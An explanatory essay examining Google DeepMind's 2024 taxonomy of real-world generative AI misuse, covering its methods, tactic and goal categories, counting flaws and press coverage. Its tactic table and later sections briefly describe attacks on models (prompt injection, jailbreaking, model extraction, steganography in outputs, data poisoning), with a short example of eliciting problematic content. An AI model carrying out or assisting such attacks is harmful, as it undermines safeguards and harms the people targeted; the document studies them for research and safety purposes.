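# Google DeepMind's Taxonomy of Real-World Generative AI Misuse

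## What the study asked and how it collected its cases

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. They became widely used after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and newspapers soon reported on cloned voices in telephone scams, fake photographs of news events and sexual images of people who had never posed for them. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) collected such stories from January 2023 to early March 2024 and sorted them by what the people involved had done and what they seemed to want. Of the six authors, Nahema Marchal, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Rachel Xu and Beth Goldberg came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats such as misinformation, and Rasmi Elasmar came from Google.org, the company's charitable arm.

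Earlier research on malicious AI mostly described scenarios of what criminals or hostile states might do. Incident databases, by contrast, are public collections of reported harms involving AI. Marchal and colleagues name three: the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and press reports; the AI incidents monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; and the AIAAIC repository, which also covers algorithms and automation. These databases cover a very wide range of incidents, from robotaxi crashes to fraud, and their editors concentrate on the resulting harm. A company's trust and safety team, which works to stop abuse of its products, could learn little from either the research or the databases about which capabilities people were abusing, in what combinations and to what end, so Marchal and colleagues set out to provide that information.

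### What counts as misuse

The paper defines misuse as "the deliberate use of generative AI tools by individuals and organisations" to carry out or assist actions that may cause harm. The definition also covers attacks on generative AI systems themselves. It builds on one that Taís Blauth, Oskar Gstrein and Andrej Zwitter proposed in a 2022 overview of AI crime.

"Deliberate" means that a person must be behind the act, so the definition excludes accidents, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or giving a biased answer unprompted. "May" means that an act can count even if it caused no harm. The act also need not be malicious or break a rule. The definition therefore covers a researcher who demonstrates an attack on a model, and a campaign team that circulates flattering synthetic pictures of its candidate without disclosing that they are synthetic.

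404 Media, a technology news site that covered the paper in July 2024, found it curious that Google's researchers had left out Google's own failures, such as search answers that told users to eat glue. The paper's definition of misuse excludes these failures because nobody was misusing anything. That boundary is reasonable for a study of tactics, but it means the dataset contains almost no harm for which the developer alone is to blame.

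The boundary also makes the study's numbers hard to compare with those of the databases. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the databases' definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, AIAAIC accepts potential harm, and the OECD requires harm that has already happened. None of the three requires intent. The misuse study is stricter than all of them about intent but looser than the OECD about harm.

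### From a keyword list to 191 cases

The researchers first reviewed academic papers and grey literature (reports published outside journals) on malicious uses of generative AI. They drafted an initial set of categories from this review, then tested and extended it using news reports.

The researchers searched for reports in two ways. They used a proprietary social listening tool, which gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, including X, Reddit, blogs and established news outlets. The paper does not name the tool or give its settings, so outsiders cannot rerun that part of the search. The researchers also manually searched reputable news sources and blogs for articles published between 1 January 2023 and 5 March 2024. The paper lists the keywords for this second search. They combined terms for the technology, such as "deepfake" (realistic synthetic or altered media, usually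 showing a real person) and product names like GPT, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, with terms related to harm, which ranged from "harass" and "victim" to words as general as "use" and "data".

All the ordinary words on the search list are English, and the list names no voice-cloning product. So the search was less likely to find a Portuguese story about a cloned voice than an English one about a Midjourney picture.

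After removing duplicates and items outside the definition, the authors had 191 cases. They do not report how many came from each route or how many they discarded.

Two authors then read every report independently and noted the tactics in it, meaning the specific ways someone had used or attacked a model. They revised the categories as new patterns appeared and discussed each disagreement until they agreed. Where the reporting allowed, they also recorded who was involved, whom or what those people had targeted, and what their goals were. They inferred these goals from context and describe them in a footnote as "an educated guess."

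The paper reports no agreement statistic. The usual choice, Cohen's kappa, takes the observed rate of agreement between two readers, pₒ, subtracts the rate that chance alone would produce, pₑ, and divides by the largest possible gain over chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Consensus after discussion shows only that two colleagues eventually agreed. Kappa would have shown how often they agreed before discussion, and so how likely a third reader would be to assign the same labels. Because the categories kept changing during the reading, a meaningful figure would have required reading the cases again with the final list.

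A third reader can't easily try either, because the paper links to many of its source stories in footnotes and examples but not to the coded dataset. Marchal and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the programme also lists a short talk on *Generative AI Misuse* for 27 July. The paper seems never to have appeared in a journal. For the workshop, the authors changed the end of the subtitle from "Insights from Real-World Data" to "Insights from Media Data", which is more accurate.

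### What reaches the news

An act of misuse can enter such a dataset only if somebody writes about it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path into a public incident database as a funnel with four filters. Someone has to detect the harm, someone has to recognise that AI caused it, the record has to reach a person who will report it, and the database has to pick up the report. In the misuse study, the authors' own search replaced the last filter.

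Biases at successive filters multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fake video of a senator has a 90% chance of passing each of four filters and an AI-written phishing email has a 50% chance. About 66% of the videos and 6% of the emails would reach the database, so the videos would look about ten times as common as the emails even if both were equally common.

The events most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and novel, with English-speaking victims who have money and can make themselves heard. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependency or subtle persuasion seldom produce a reportable event. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on 1,901 incidents, the databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking AI firms.

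Marchal and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that news outlets favour sensational incidents and those that directly affect what people see and hear, and that the study may miss covert uses. Their example is an attacker using a model to disguise malicious code from security filters. The public would not see this happen, and a company that caught it might not disclose it. They also call the study a snapshot, taken when most of the models involved still worked from text prompts, and expect new forms of misuse as models gain capabilities.

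In *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, a summary for Google DeepMind's website, Marchal and Xu (2024) also cautioned that the dataset can't be used to compare generative AI misuse with older methods of deception, such as image editing or content farms staffed by people. They added that anecdotal evidence suggested the older methods were still more common. The 191 cases show how people misused generative AI, but not how much of all deception involved it.

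### One report, thousands of acts

404 Media agreed that media reports give a biased picture but disagreed about the direction of the bias. The authors worried that sensational material would crowd out other cases. The site's reporter, who had for years covered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII, sexual material made with an adult's likeness without consent), argued that NCII was underreported despite all the coverage, because publications hesitate to write about pornography and each story points to more individual abuses than a reporter can count.

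The example was a seller on Patreon, a site where followers pay creators by subscription, who had made 53,190 non-consensual images of celebrities before Patreon closed the account. The original story, 404 Media's *How Makers of Nonconsensual AI Porn Make a Living on Patreon*, covered three such accounts. It came out after the study's search had ended, so it is not among the 191. If it had come out earlier, it would probably have counted as one case, or at most a few. A single doctored photograph of a politician also counted as one case. The same reporter noted that the online groups where the fake nude images of Taylor Swift first circulated were active before that story broke in January 2024 and had posted such material every day since.

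404 Media concluded that the paper was probably right in its direction but nowhere near the true scale. The criticism about scale is hard to answer, and 404 Media is well placed to make it because it published several of the study's source reports. It is less clear whether the criticism also undermines the proportions between categories. Content farms also produce thousands of articles, and one story about a scam may represent the work of a whole call centre. Correcting the proportions would require the average number of acts per report in each category, which the paper does not provide.

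Incident databases have not solved the problem of how to count cases either. Sidhu and colleagues list as open questions when one incident ends, whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times, and how to count harm that a single model spreads across many people. The AI Incident Database avoids counting an event more than once by grouping the articles about it. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or more than four reports per incident. Removing duplicates, as the DeepMind study did, serves the same purpose. Neither step helps when one article describes thousands of acts. The study also switches loosely between "incidents", "media reports" and "cases". It acknowledges that one report may document several instances of misuse but gives no rule for splitting them.

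### Why more reports need not mean more misuse

Counts of this kind invite comparison over time, and later work on incident monitoring explains why that is risky. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how often harm occurs per unit of use, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report the harm. Put roughly,

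reports = harm per use × amount of use × share reported

If the use of voice cloning and the number of scams both double, and the share of scams that reach the press rises by half, reports triple even though each use is no more dangerous than before. If only press interest grows, reports rise while the number of scams stays the same.

Self-driving cars offer a rare check on press-based data, because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The monthly figures had a correlation of only 0.123, and the correlation remained weak after allowing for reporting delays. The researchers then sorted the months in each series into phases borrowed from epidemic surveillance, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two series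 agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.062. Car crashes are very different from deepfakes, but they leave physical evidence and companies must report them by law. Misuse by anonymous people leaves less evidence, and there is little reason to expect the press to track it better.

There is no official record of deepfakes to check against. The same researchers took 296 incidents, drawn from 1,114 reports, from the AI Incident Database and found that the monthly count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, just as the misuse study's period began. When they adjusted for press attention and the availability of deepfake software, the break in the series moved back to March 2022. The adjustment is crude, since it measures availability by the stars that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even so, the result is a reason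 not to treat 2023 totals as a baseline for later years.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public excitement about AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. Its authors suspect that underreporting is by far the larger effect.

Such cautions are easily overlooked. Abraham and colleagues recount that a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed the finding to a "study".

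### The remedy from aviation

Marchal and colleagues ask for better and more comprehensive anonymised data, and point to aviation's system for sharing safety information. The US Federal Aviation Administration and the airline industry launched that system, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), in 2007. Operators voluntarily submit sensitive records, and analysts remove names and combine safety reports with flight-recorder and surveillance data. Under the programme's rules, nobody may use the material to punish anyone. The non-profit MITRE Corporation serves as a trusted intermediary so that participants cannot directly see one another's data.

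AI providers already screen prompts and outputs with automated classifiers and review their logs, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, so they see misuse that journalists never hear about. Pooling these records could reveal covert cases and give some idea of how many acts of misuse a news report represents.

MITRE has since built a similar system, the AI Incident Sharing initiative, in which trusted contributors exchange protected, anonymised data. MITRE (2024) announced it in September 2024 and compared it directly to ASIAS. For the following year, MITRE (2025) planned to speed up the sharing of information about attacks on AI-enabled systems and their failures. This covers only part of what the DeepMind study means by misuse, which also includes voice-cloning scams, where the system works as its makers intended.

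Even aviation still has gaps. After the 2025 mid-air collision over the Potomac, the US accident investigator, NTSB (2026), listed a lack of proactive data sharing and safety analysis among the shortcomings of the aviation administration and the Army. AI has a further difficulty that airlines don't because, as 404 Media pointed out, anyone can download an image model and free software and make non-consensual intimate imagery on a home computer, where no company keeps a log to share.

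## How a case is classified: tactics, goals and strategies

Marchal and colleagues classify each case by its tactics, its goal and its strategy. A strategy is a recurring pattern that combines a goal with particular tactics, uses and targets. A case can have several tactics but only one primary goal. For example, a seller of sexual deepfakes and a troll who makes one to silence a journalist both use the tactic of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but the seller's goal is profit and the troll's is harassment.

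### The tactics

The main division among tactics is between exploitation and compromise. Exploitation means misusing something a model can do, such as imitate a voice, while the model works as intended. Compromise means attacking the model itself or its training data. The difference matters to developers because they can try to close a vulnerability, but abusers often exploit abilities that developers are working to improve, such as photorealism.

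| Type | Tactic | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: human likeness | Impersonation | Assumes a real person's identity and acts in their name |
| | Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's face, voice or other identifying features |
| | Sockpuppeting | Creates invented online personas or accounts |
| | NCII | Makes sexually explicit material with an adult's likeness, without consent |
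| | CSAM | Makes sexually explicit material depicting children |
| Exploitation: things other than people | Falsification | Fabricates evidence, documents or events and presents them as real |
| | Intellectual property infringement | Uses somebody's protected work without permission |
| | Counterfeit | Imitates a work, brand or style and passes it off as genuine |
| Exploitation: use of the output | Scaling and amplification | Automates or multiplies work such as writing and posting |
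| | Targeting and personalisation | Tailors output to particular people |
| Compromise: the model | Prompt injection | Manipulates a model's instructions to get unintended output |
| | Adversarial input | Makes small changes to an input so that the model errs |
| | Jailbreaking | Gets round a model's safety restrictions |
| | Model diversion | Repurposes a trained model against its developer's intentions |
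| | Model extraction | Obtains the internal design or parameters of a model |
| | Steganography | Hides messages in a model's output |
| Compromise: the data | Poisoning | Corrupts training data to change a model's behaviour |
| | Privacy compromise | Exposes private information in training data |
| | Data exfiltration | Illicitly obtains the training data |

Marchal and colleagues say there are eight compromise tactics, but their table lists nine and their text defines all nine. They don't explain the discrepancy. They do call prompt injection a form of adversarial input, so merging those two would give eight.

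Some of the compromise tactics are similar. Prompt injection and adversarial input are usually meant to produce a harmful or wrong answer to a single query, whereas jailbreaking is meant to remove the safeguards altogether. Other compromise tactics hardly look like attacks. Hiding a message in a generated picture damages neither the model nor its data, so steganography would fit the definition of exploitation at least as well. An example of model diversion is DarkBERT, which researchers made by further training an openly available language model on text from the dark web. The original model's developers may not have foreseen that use, but it was hardly an attack on their model.

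### Three questions about human likeness

Marchal and colleagues separate the tactics that depict people by whether the person is real or invented, whether the depiction is static or interacts in real time, and how someone uses the depiction. They chose these criteria because they think the differences matter for trust and safety work.

The tactic is impersonation if the output shows a real person who seems to be acting in the moment, and appropriated likeness if it shows a real person at a fixed moment. An example of appropriated likeness is a photograph of Indian wrestlers detained during a protest, doctored to make them appear to be smiling. If the person is invented and acts in the world, the tactic is sockpuppeting, as with the network of fake accounts that defended the United Arab Emirates' presidency of a climate summit. Marchal and colleagues consider depictions of people acting in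 the moment especially risky because they resemble everyday experience and so easily mislead people.

The taxonomy has no separate tactic for a still picture of an invented person, so its classification depends only on how it is used. If it is the profile photo of a fake account, it is part of sockpuppeting. If someone passes it off as a news photo, falsification is probably the closest fit.

NCII and CSAM (child sexual abuse material) are classified separately whatever the answers, even though making them may involve any of the other three human-likeness tactics. They are kept separate because they do exceptional damage and because companies handle them differently. Platforms generally prohibit them regardless of how anyone uses them, whereas a moderator reviewing a fake picture of a politician in a foreign city has to know whether it is satire, advertising or a smear.

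### The goals

Marchal and colleagues list sixteen goals. Nine are adversarial, meaning they involve plainly illegal acts or a clear intent to harm: scams and fraud, market manipulation, terrorism and extremism, cyberattacks, civil unrest, surveillance, child exploitation and abuse, hate, and harassment. Five are "not inherently adversarial": opinion manipulation, monetisation and profit, reach (showing a message or brand to as many people as possible), subversion (opposing the powerful), and parody. One goal, research into models' weaknesses, is classed as benevolent. The last, "unclear", covers cases that fit no other goal.

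The taxonomy places opinion manipulation beside parody because people can try to sway opinion without explicitly intending harm, even if harm follows. Its cases include consultants who fabricated favourable news stories for a Philadelphia sheriff's campaign website, and Argentine campaign staff who produced pictures of their presidential candidate as a soldier in battle. Both teams were trying to make a politician look good, as campaign teams normally do.

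Interviews around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India support this reasoning. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues spoke to 72 people, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, and often made the use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk. One consultant made a candidate's picture cartoonish so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and believed the message still got across.

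Daepp and colleagues sort depictions of candidates by whether they promote or attack the candidate and whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden. They reserve the word "deepfake" for attacks that hide their use of AI. The DeepMind scheme does not classify cases by whether the use of AI was disclosed. This is an important omission, because Marchal and colleagues attribute the harm in their campaign cases to the lack of disclosure.

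The same goal also covers faked recordings of politicians and attempts to keep people from voting. "Not inherently adversarial" therefore describes what people who share a goal might intend, and doesn't establish whether a particular case was adversarial.

The authors' table classifies market manipulation as adversarial, but their text lists it among the goals that people may pursue without meaning harm. The table is more convincing, because they define the goal as controlling or artificially affecting the price of securities. They also say they identified all sixteen goals by analysing the dataset, yet market manipulation and surveillance are missing from their count of tactics by goal.

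### The strategies

In a celebrity scam advertisement, a typical strategy, somebody impersonates a famous person (the tactic) to promote a fraudulent investment (the use) and take the audience's money (the goal). Astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, combines opinion manipulation with sockpuppeting and amplification. An appendix to the paper lists such combinations for seven of the sixteen goals. Marchal and colleagues think these strategies are worth separating because they show the steps people take, and different steps may call for different countermeasures.

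Some strategies are much broader than others. "Voter suppression" has a single entry, in which someone impersonates a politician to give misleading election information. "Phishing scam" includes model-written mass emails, imitation of a company's trademark, romance scams using invented personas, and calls in the voice of a relative in distress, which an email filter would not stop.

Some strategy names also appear under more than one goal, so a name is informative only together with its goal. Content farming, the mass production of cheap articles, falls under the goal of profit when the aim is advertising revenue and under the goal of reach when the aim is a higher search ranking. Defamation falls under opinion manipulation when the target is a politician or dissident, and under harassment when the target is a celebrity or private individual.

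The diagram in Marchal and Xu's summary differs from the appendix. It connects terrorism to propaganda, which has no entry in the appendix, and cyberattacks to information theft, which the appendix lists under scams and fraud.

### Two cases, layer by layer

In January 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer at the company's British head office, inviting the employee to a video meeting about confidential transactions. Police said fraudsters had faked everyone else in the meeting (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). The employee authorised transfers to five local bank accounts, and the company lost about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million. Prakash (2024) identified the company as Arup in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*.

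The case is classified as exploitation because nobody attacked a model. The tactic is impersonation, and the goal is scam and fraud, which is adversarial. The strategy is a phishing scam in which someone poses as a senior colleague to steal funds.

The question about real-time interaction is harder to answer. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, police believed that the fraudsters had prerecorded the meeting using public clips of the officer they were imitating. The fraudsters never interacted with the employee on the call, but ended it on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

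Strictly speaking, the depiction was static. It still counts as impersonation because Marchal and colleagues require only that the output "ostensibly" act in real time. That is sensible, since the appearance of a live meeting fooled the employee. But it groups recordings with deepfakes that can respond, even though the two require different defences. Hong Kong police advise people to ask a suspicious caller to turn their head, or to test the caller through conversation, and a recording would fail both tests because it can't respond.

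The other case began on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary. Voters received phone calls in a voice like President Biden's, urging them to skip the primary and save their votes for November. Gomez (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, put the number of calls in the thousands. According to investigators cited in the AI Incident Database's *Fake Biden Voice in Robocall Misleads New Hampshire Democratic Voters*, Steve Kramer, a consultant employed by the rival candidate Dean Phillips, hired Paul Carpenter to make the recording. Phillips distanced himself from the affair. The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, fined Kramer $6 million (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024).

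This too is exploitation by impersonation, but the goal is opinion manipulation and the strategy is voter suppression. The act drew a $6 million fine, yet its assigned goal is "not inherently adversarial". That goal fits awkwardly because the caller wanted to change what people did on Tuesday, regardless of what they thought of the candidates. None of the sixteen goals is election interference. The taxonomy also leaves out the false caller ID, which made the calls appear to come from a former chair of the state party, because faking it took no generative AI.

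Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* reports that these calls were also recordings. Politicians also use their own cloned voices in automated calls to address voters in other languages, and the appendix classifies those calls as appropriated likeness. Both kinds of call play a synthetic version of a real politician's voice, and the obvious difference is that only the second kind has the politician's consent. The three framing questions don't ask about consent, and "appropriated" is an odd word for a voice used with its owner's permission.

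### Where the categories slip

In February 2024, two activist groups used synthetic voices of people killed in school shootings to make recordings in which the victims seemed to plead with Congress to act on gun violence. In August 2023, TikTok creators gave synthetic voices to dead or missing children, who appeared to describe what had happened to them. Marchal and colleagues call this strategy "digital resurrection". In their appendix, they classify it as impersonation when someone uses dead victims' voices to plead for a cause, and as sockpuppeting when someone tries to gain reach by making videos in which dead people narrate their own deaths.

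Marchal and colleagues define sockpuppeting as involving "entirely synthetic personas", but a murdered child was a real person. The narrator is arguably partly fictional, since the TikTok creators invented a voice and a script and attached a child's name to them, but the activists also attributed words to people who never spoke them. Marchal and colleagues do not explain why they classified the two cases differently.

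The goal assigned to the gun-reform recordings is also inconsistent. The appendix puts them under opinion manipulation, while the main text discusses them under reach. Either choice is defensible, since activists want both to reach an audience and to influence it, but each case is supposed to have only one primary goal.

The tactic a coder assigns to a case seems to depend on the goal. Separating tactics from goals is useful only if a coder can decide one without knowing the other. Otherwise, a pattern such as "people seeking reach use invented personas" may partly result from how the cases were coded.

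Harassment cases involving cloned voices are similarly hard to classify. Clips that made voice actors appear to read out their own home addresses counted as appropriated likeness, while clips that made celebrities appear to say racist things counted as impersonation, even though harassers faked a real person's speech in both cases. Misclassifications of this kind stay within the human-likeness group, so that group is more reliable than the distinction between impersonation and the tactics closest to it.

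The example for privacy compromise has a more basic problem, which is that it doesn't show the tactic. Privacy compromise means extracting material from a model's training data, but the example is a news story about Samsung banning ChatGPT from company devices after employees leaked confidential material by putting it into the chatbot. This is better described as carelessness than as misuse under the paper's definition, since the employees were not attacking the system or, as far as anyone reported, trying to do harm. The paper's count of tactics by goal also lists research as the goal of every privacy compromise, and the Samsung employees were not testing ChatGPT for weaknesses. The story was therefore either left out of the count or given the wrong goal.

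### Sorting by harm or by cause instead

Sidhu and colleagues divide the other main schemes into those that record why an incident happened and those that record what harm it did. They see no need to choose one, because the schemes serve different purposes and a database can use several at once.

Whether the two worked cases are classified alike depends on the taxonomy. The AI Incident Database applies two taxonomies from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. The first covers causes, and it codes both the robocall and the Hong Kong video call as human, intentional and post-deployment. The second covers areas of risk, and it places the robocall under disinformation and influence at scale and the video call under fraud and scams. The OECD's *AI-Generated Biden Robocalls Lead to Voter Suppression Charges* (2024) classifies the robocall by the interests it damaged, namely the public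 interest and human or fundamental rights.

A lawyer or election official would want to know about those interests. A safety team at a company that sells voice cloning would find the label "impersonation" more useful, because it connects a bank transfer in Hong Kong with a primary in New Hampshire. Somebody copied a real person's voice without permission in each case, so the same restriction on cloning might have hindered both. Tactics can also suggest when to intervene somewhere other than the model. To counter NCII, Marchal and colleagues propose restricting prompts and cleaning training data, but for phishing they put more emphasis on warning the public about the deception in advance.

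Sorting by cause can hide such differences. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by type of harm, who suffered it and what went wrong. The most common failure was "malicious use", with 198 occurrences. That category includes disinformation, fraud, defamation, sexual deepfakes and security threats, which DeepMind's scheme would divide among many tactics. But because Li and colleagues also recorded who was harmed, they could show that most incidents harmed people who had never used the system involved. DeepMind's tactic labels don't record victims or severity, so a prank call and a $25 million theft can both be classified as impersonation.

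*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) groups deepfakes, jailbreaking and prompt injection under "misuse" rather than separating exploitation from compromise. It links threats to the kinds of loss a business might suffer, and its misuse category covered 81 of 133 incidents from 2025. This grouping may be good enough for a company estimating its liabilities, but a safety team would have to divide the category again before deciding what to fix. The grouping has some basis, because people may jailbreak a model in order to exploit it. The DeepMind scheme allows for this by letting one case carry both labels, provided the news report describes how the user got the model to comply.

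## What the counts show and how to read them

Marchal and colleagues gave each of their 191 cases one label for every tactic they noted in it, for a total of 249 labels. Of these, 219 (88%) were for exploitation and 30 (12%) were for compromise, meaning attacks on a model or its training data. The researchers concluded that most misuse reported in 2023 and early 2024 used easily accessible capabilities and required minimal technical expertise.

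The count supports the first part of that conclusion. The part about expertise is an inference, because the paper describes no rating of how much skill each case required. Compromising an AI system can also be easy. In the paper's example of prompt injection, a user got ChatGPT to list problematic websites by asking which ones to avoid. The inference is still reasonable for most of the dataset, since cloning a voice or generating a picture usually required only a consumer product.

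### Tactics and goals

Impersonation was the most common tactic, with 55 labels. Scaling and amplification had 34, sockpuppeting 31, falsification 29, NCII 22 and appropriated likeness 20. The five tactics that depict people, including CSAM, account for 137 labels, or 55% of the total.

Marchal and colleagues also noted which kinds of output each exploitation tactic involved. One use of a tactic can involve several kinds, so the total is 258 rather than 219. Audio (28) and video (21) make up 49 of the 56 entries for impersonation. Sockpuppeting relied mainly on text (18) and images (17), as one would expect of fake accounts with a profile picture and a description.

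| Goal | Labels | Share of all 249 | Share of the 212 outside research | Most common tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion manipulation | 66 | 27% | 31% | Impersonation 20, falsification 14 |
| Monetisation and profit | 51 | 20% | 24% | Scaling 14, NCII 11 |
| Scam and fraud | 45 | 18% | 21% | Impersonation 22, scaling 7 |
| Research | 37 | 15% | – | Prompt injection 11 |
| Harassment | 16 | 6% | 8% | NCII 8, CSAM 4 |
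| Reach | 9 | 4% | 4% | Intellectual property infringement 3 |
| Eight others, including "unclear" | 25 | 10% | 12% | |

The opinion manipulation cases included forgery and ordinary campaign material. In a fake address, Vladimir Putin appeared to declare martial law after Ukrainian forces entered Russian territory. In the United States, the House Republicans' campaign arm ran an advertisement with AI-generated pictures of national parks turned into migrant tent cities.

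People seeking profit filled online shops with cheap AI-generated books, including travel guides, or charged customers to "undress" women in photographs. The fraud cases include the $25 million video call in Hong Kong and websites posing as ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard. In the harassment cases, high school students made a racist deepfake of a principal, and bullies circulated fake nude images of girls at their schools. Every target of intimate imagery in these cases was female.

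Harassment's 6% share understates how much of the dataset concerns sexual abuse. NCII and CSAM together have 31 labels, or 12%, and only 12 of those fall under harassment. Another 13 fall under profit because the people involved were selling the material. The goal of child exploitation and abuse has just three labels, although CSAM has nine.

Market manipulation is one of the two goals without any labels, even though the dataset includes the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly unsettled US share prices in May 2023. Marchal and colleagues must have assigned it a different primary goal, presumably because nothing showed that its maker was trying to move prices.

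### Shares of labels, not of cases

The goal of opinion manipulation accounts for 66 of 249 labels, or 27%. The paper describes this as "27% of all reported cases", but 66 of the 191 cases would be 35%. The paper's figures for profit, fraud, harassment and reach are also shares of labels, as are the 13% and 12% of "reported cases" it gives for scaling and falsification.

If each case carries a given tactic at most once, dividing the tactic's count by the 191 cases gives its correct share. Impersonation then occurred in 55 cases, or 29%, scaling in 18% and falsification in 15%. The claim that nearly nine in ten cases were exploitation needs only a small adjustment. The 30 compromise labels can belong to at most 30 cases, so at least 161 cases, or 84%, involved exploitation alone.

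Goals are harder to correct, because every tactic in a case adds a label to the total for that case's goal:

labels for a goal = cases with that goal × average tactics per case

The dataset averages about 1.3 labels per case (249 / 191). A case in which a content farm fabricates articles in bulk adds two labels to profit, one for falsification and one for scaling. A case in which a scammer phones a grandmother using her grandson's voice adds only one label to fraud. Goals whose cases combine tactics therefore count for more than they should.

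The paper doesn't give the number of cases per goal, but its appendix of strategies allows a rough estimate. Scaling never appears alone in the strategies listed there for opinion manipulation, profit or fraud. If that held for the actual cases, every case labelled as scaling would also have another label, so subtracting the scaling labels would remove some of the double counting. Profit would fall from 51 to 37, fraud from 45 to 38 and opinion manipulation from 66 to 61. Other combinations of tactics would lower these numbers further. Opinion manipulation probably came first, but the paper's ranking of profit above fraud may result entirely from counting labels rather than cases.

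### Leaving out the researchers

The 37 research labels come from people who were testing or demonstrating weaknesses. Of these, 28 are for compromise, out of 30 compromise labels in total, and nine are for exploitation, as when researchers used the language model GPT-3 to send mass emails to state legislators. Excluding all 37 leaves the labels for what people did with generative AI outside research.

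That leaves 212 labels. Opinion manipulation rises to 31% of them, and compromise falls to two labels, or just under 1%. One is for Nightshade, a tool artists use to alter their pictures invisibly so that they damage any model trained on them. The other is for FreedomGPT, a chatbot offered without the usual content restrictions. Neither resembles a criminal break-in to a company's system, and the artists using Nightshade were defending their own work.

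Marchal and colleagues warn that the true number of attacks may be higher, since jailbreaking can happen without publicity. All four cases they labeled as jailbreaking come from research, but 404 Media noted that some people get past safeguards with clever prompts. A journalist writing about the victims of fake nude images may not know or mention how somebody obtained them. The near-absence of compromise outside research is therefore weaker evidence than the large number of impersonations, because impersonation is visible in the output itself.

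### Misuse that breaks no rule

The paper's third finding is about uses that are "neither overtly malicious" nor clearly against a tool's terms of service. Some political campaigns use AI without disclosing it, including for flattering synthetic pictures of candidates and automated callers that hold tailored conversations with voters. Other people mass-produce cheap articles and books. Marchal and colleagues argue that such material makes it harder to tell real portrayals from manufactured ones, burdens people with checking what they read, and could eventually distort public understanding of politics and science.

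The paper also describes the "liar's dividend", the advantage that a public figure gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated. It gives the example of an Indian politician who called scandalous audio clips deepfakes. The 191 cases show that people used generative AI in these ways, but the study did not test the predicted wider effects on trust.

The paper doesn't count these uses, and they can't be counted from its figures for goals. The five goals it calls "not inherently adversarial" account for 132 labels, or 53%, but these include celebrity sexual deepfakes made for sale and the robocalls that told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote. The paper's wording suggests much smaller numbers for the political uses. It calls undisclosed image-building "less prevalent", mentions "a handful" of cases of personalised outreach, and describes the imitation of dead people's voices for advocacy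 as marginal, though mass-produced content was more common. The paper also doesn't describe a systematic check of whether each case broke the rules of the tool involved.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's later *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that half of the AI uses it collected from 2024 elections were not deceptive, but it covers only political content.

### How the press enlarged the findings

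404 Media's *Google AI Potentially Breaking Reality Is a Feature Not a Bug* applies the third finding to "the vast majority of these harms". In the paper, that finding covers only uses such as mass-produced content and personalised political messages, which are "often" neither malicious nor against the rules. The article seems to merge this finding with the one about exploitation. Most people in the dataset were using the tools as designed, as 404 Media argued, but a fraudster who uses a voice-cloning product as designed is still malicious and may also be breaking its terms.

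Futurism, another technology site, went further and reported that "the great majority of generative AI users" were blurring the line between authenticity and deception, according to an excerpt in the blog post *How to ruin yourself*. The study can't support that claim because its authors searched for stories of misuse. It has no information about users in general, including the millions who used ChatGPT to draft letters.

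Other accounts overstated particular numbers. Pixel Envy's *Report from Google Researchers Finds Impersonation Is the Most Likely Way* quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that fake depictions of people were almost twice as common as the next most common misuse, falsifying information with text tools. That ratio matches the counts for impersonation (55) and falsification (29), but scaling and sockpuppeting were both more common than falsification, and falsification involved images more often than text.

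The Decoder's article *AI-powered opinion manipulation emerges as the biggest threat of generative models* presents the most frequent goal as the biggest threat, but the study did not measure how much damage any case did. The article also reported that most cases in the dataset involved emotionally charged images of divisive political topics. This error comes from the paper, which makes the same claim in its discussion of opinion manipulation. The paper's appendix classifies such images as falsification, which has 29 labels in the whole dataset. Under opinion manipulation, falsification has 14 labels and impersonation has 20.

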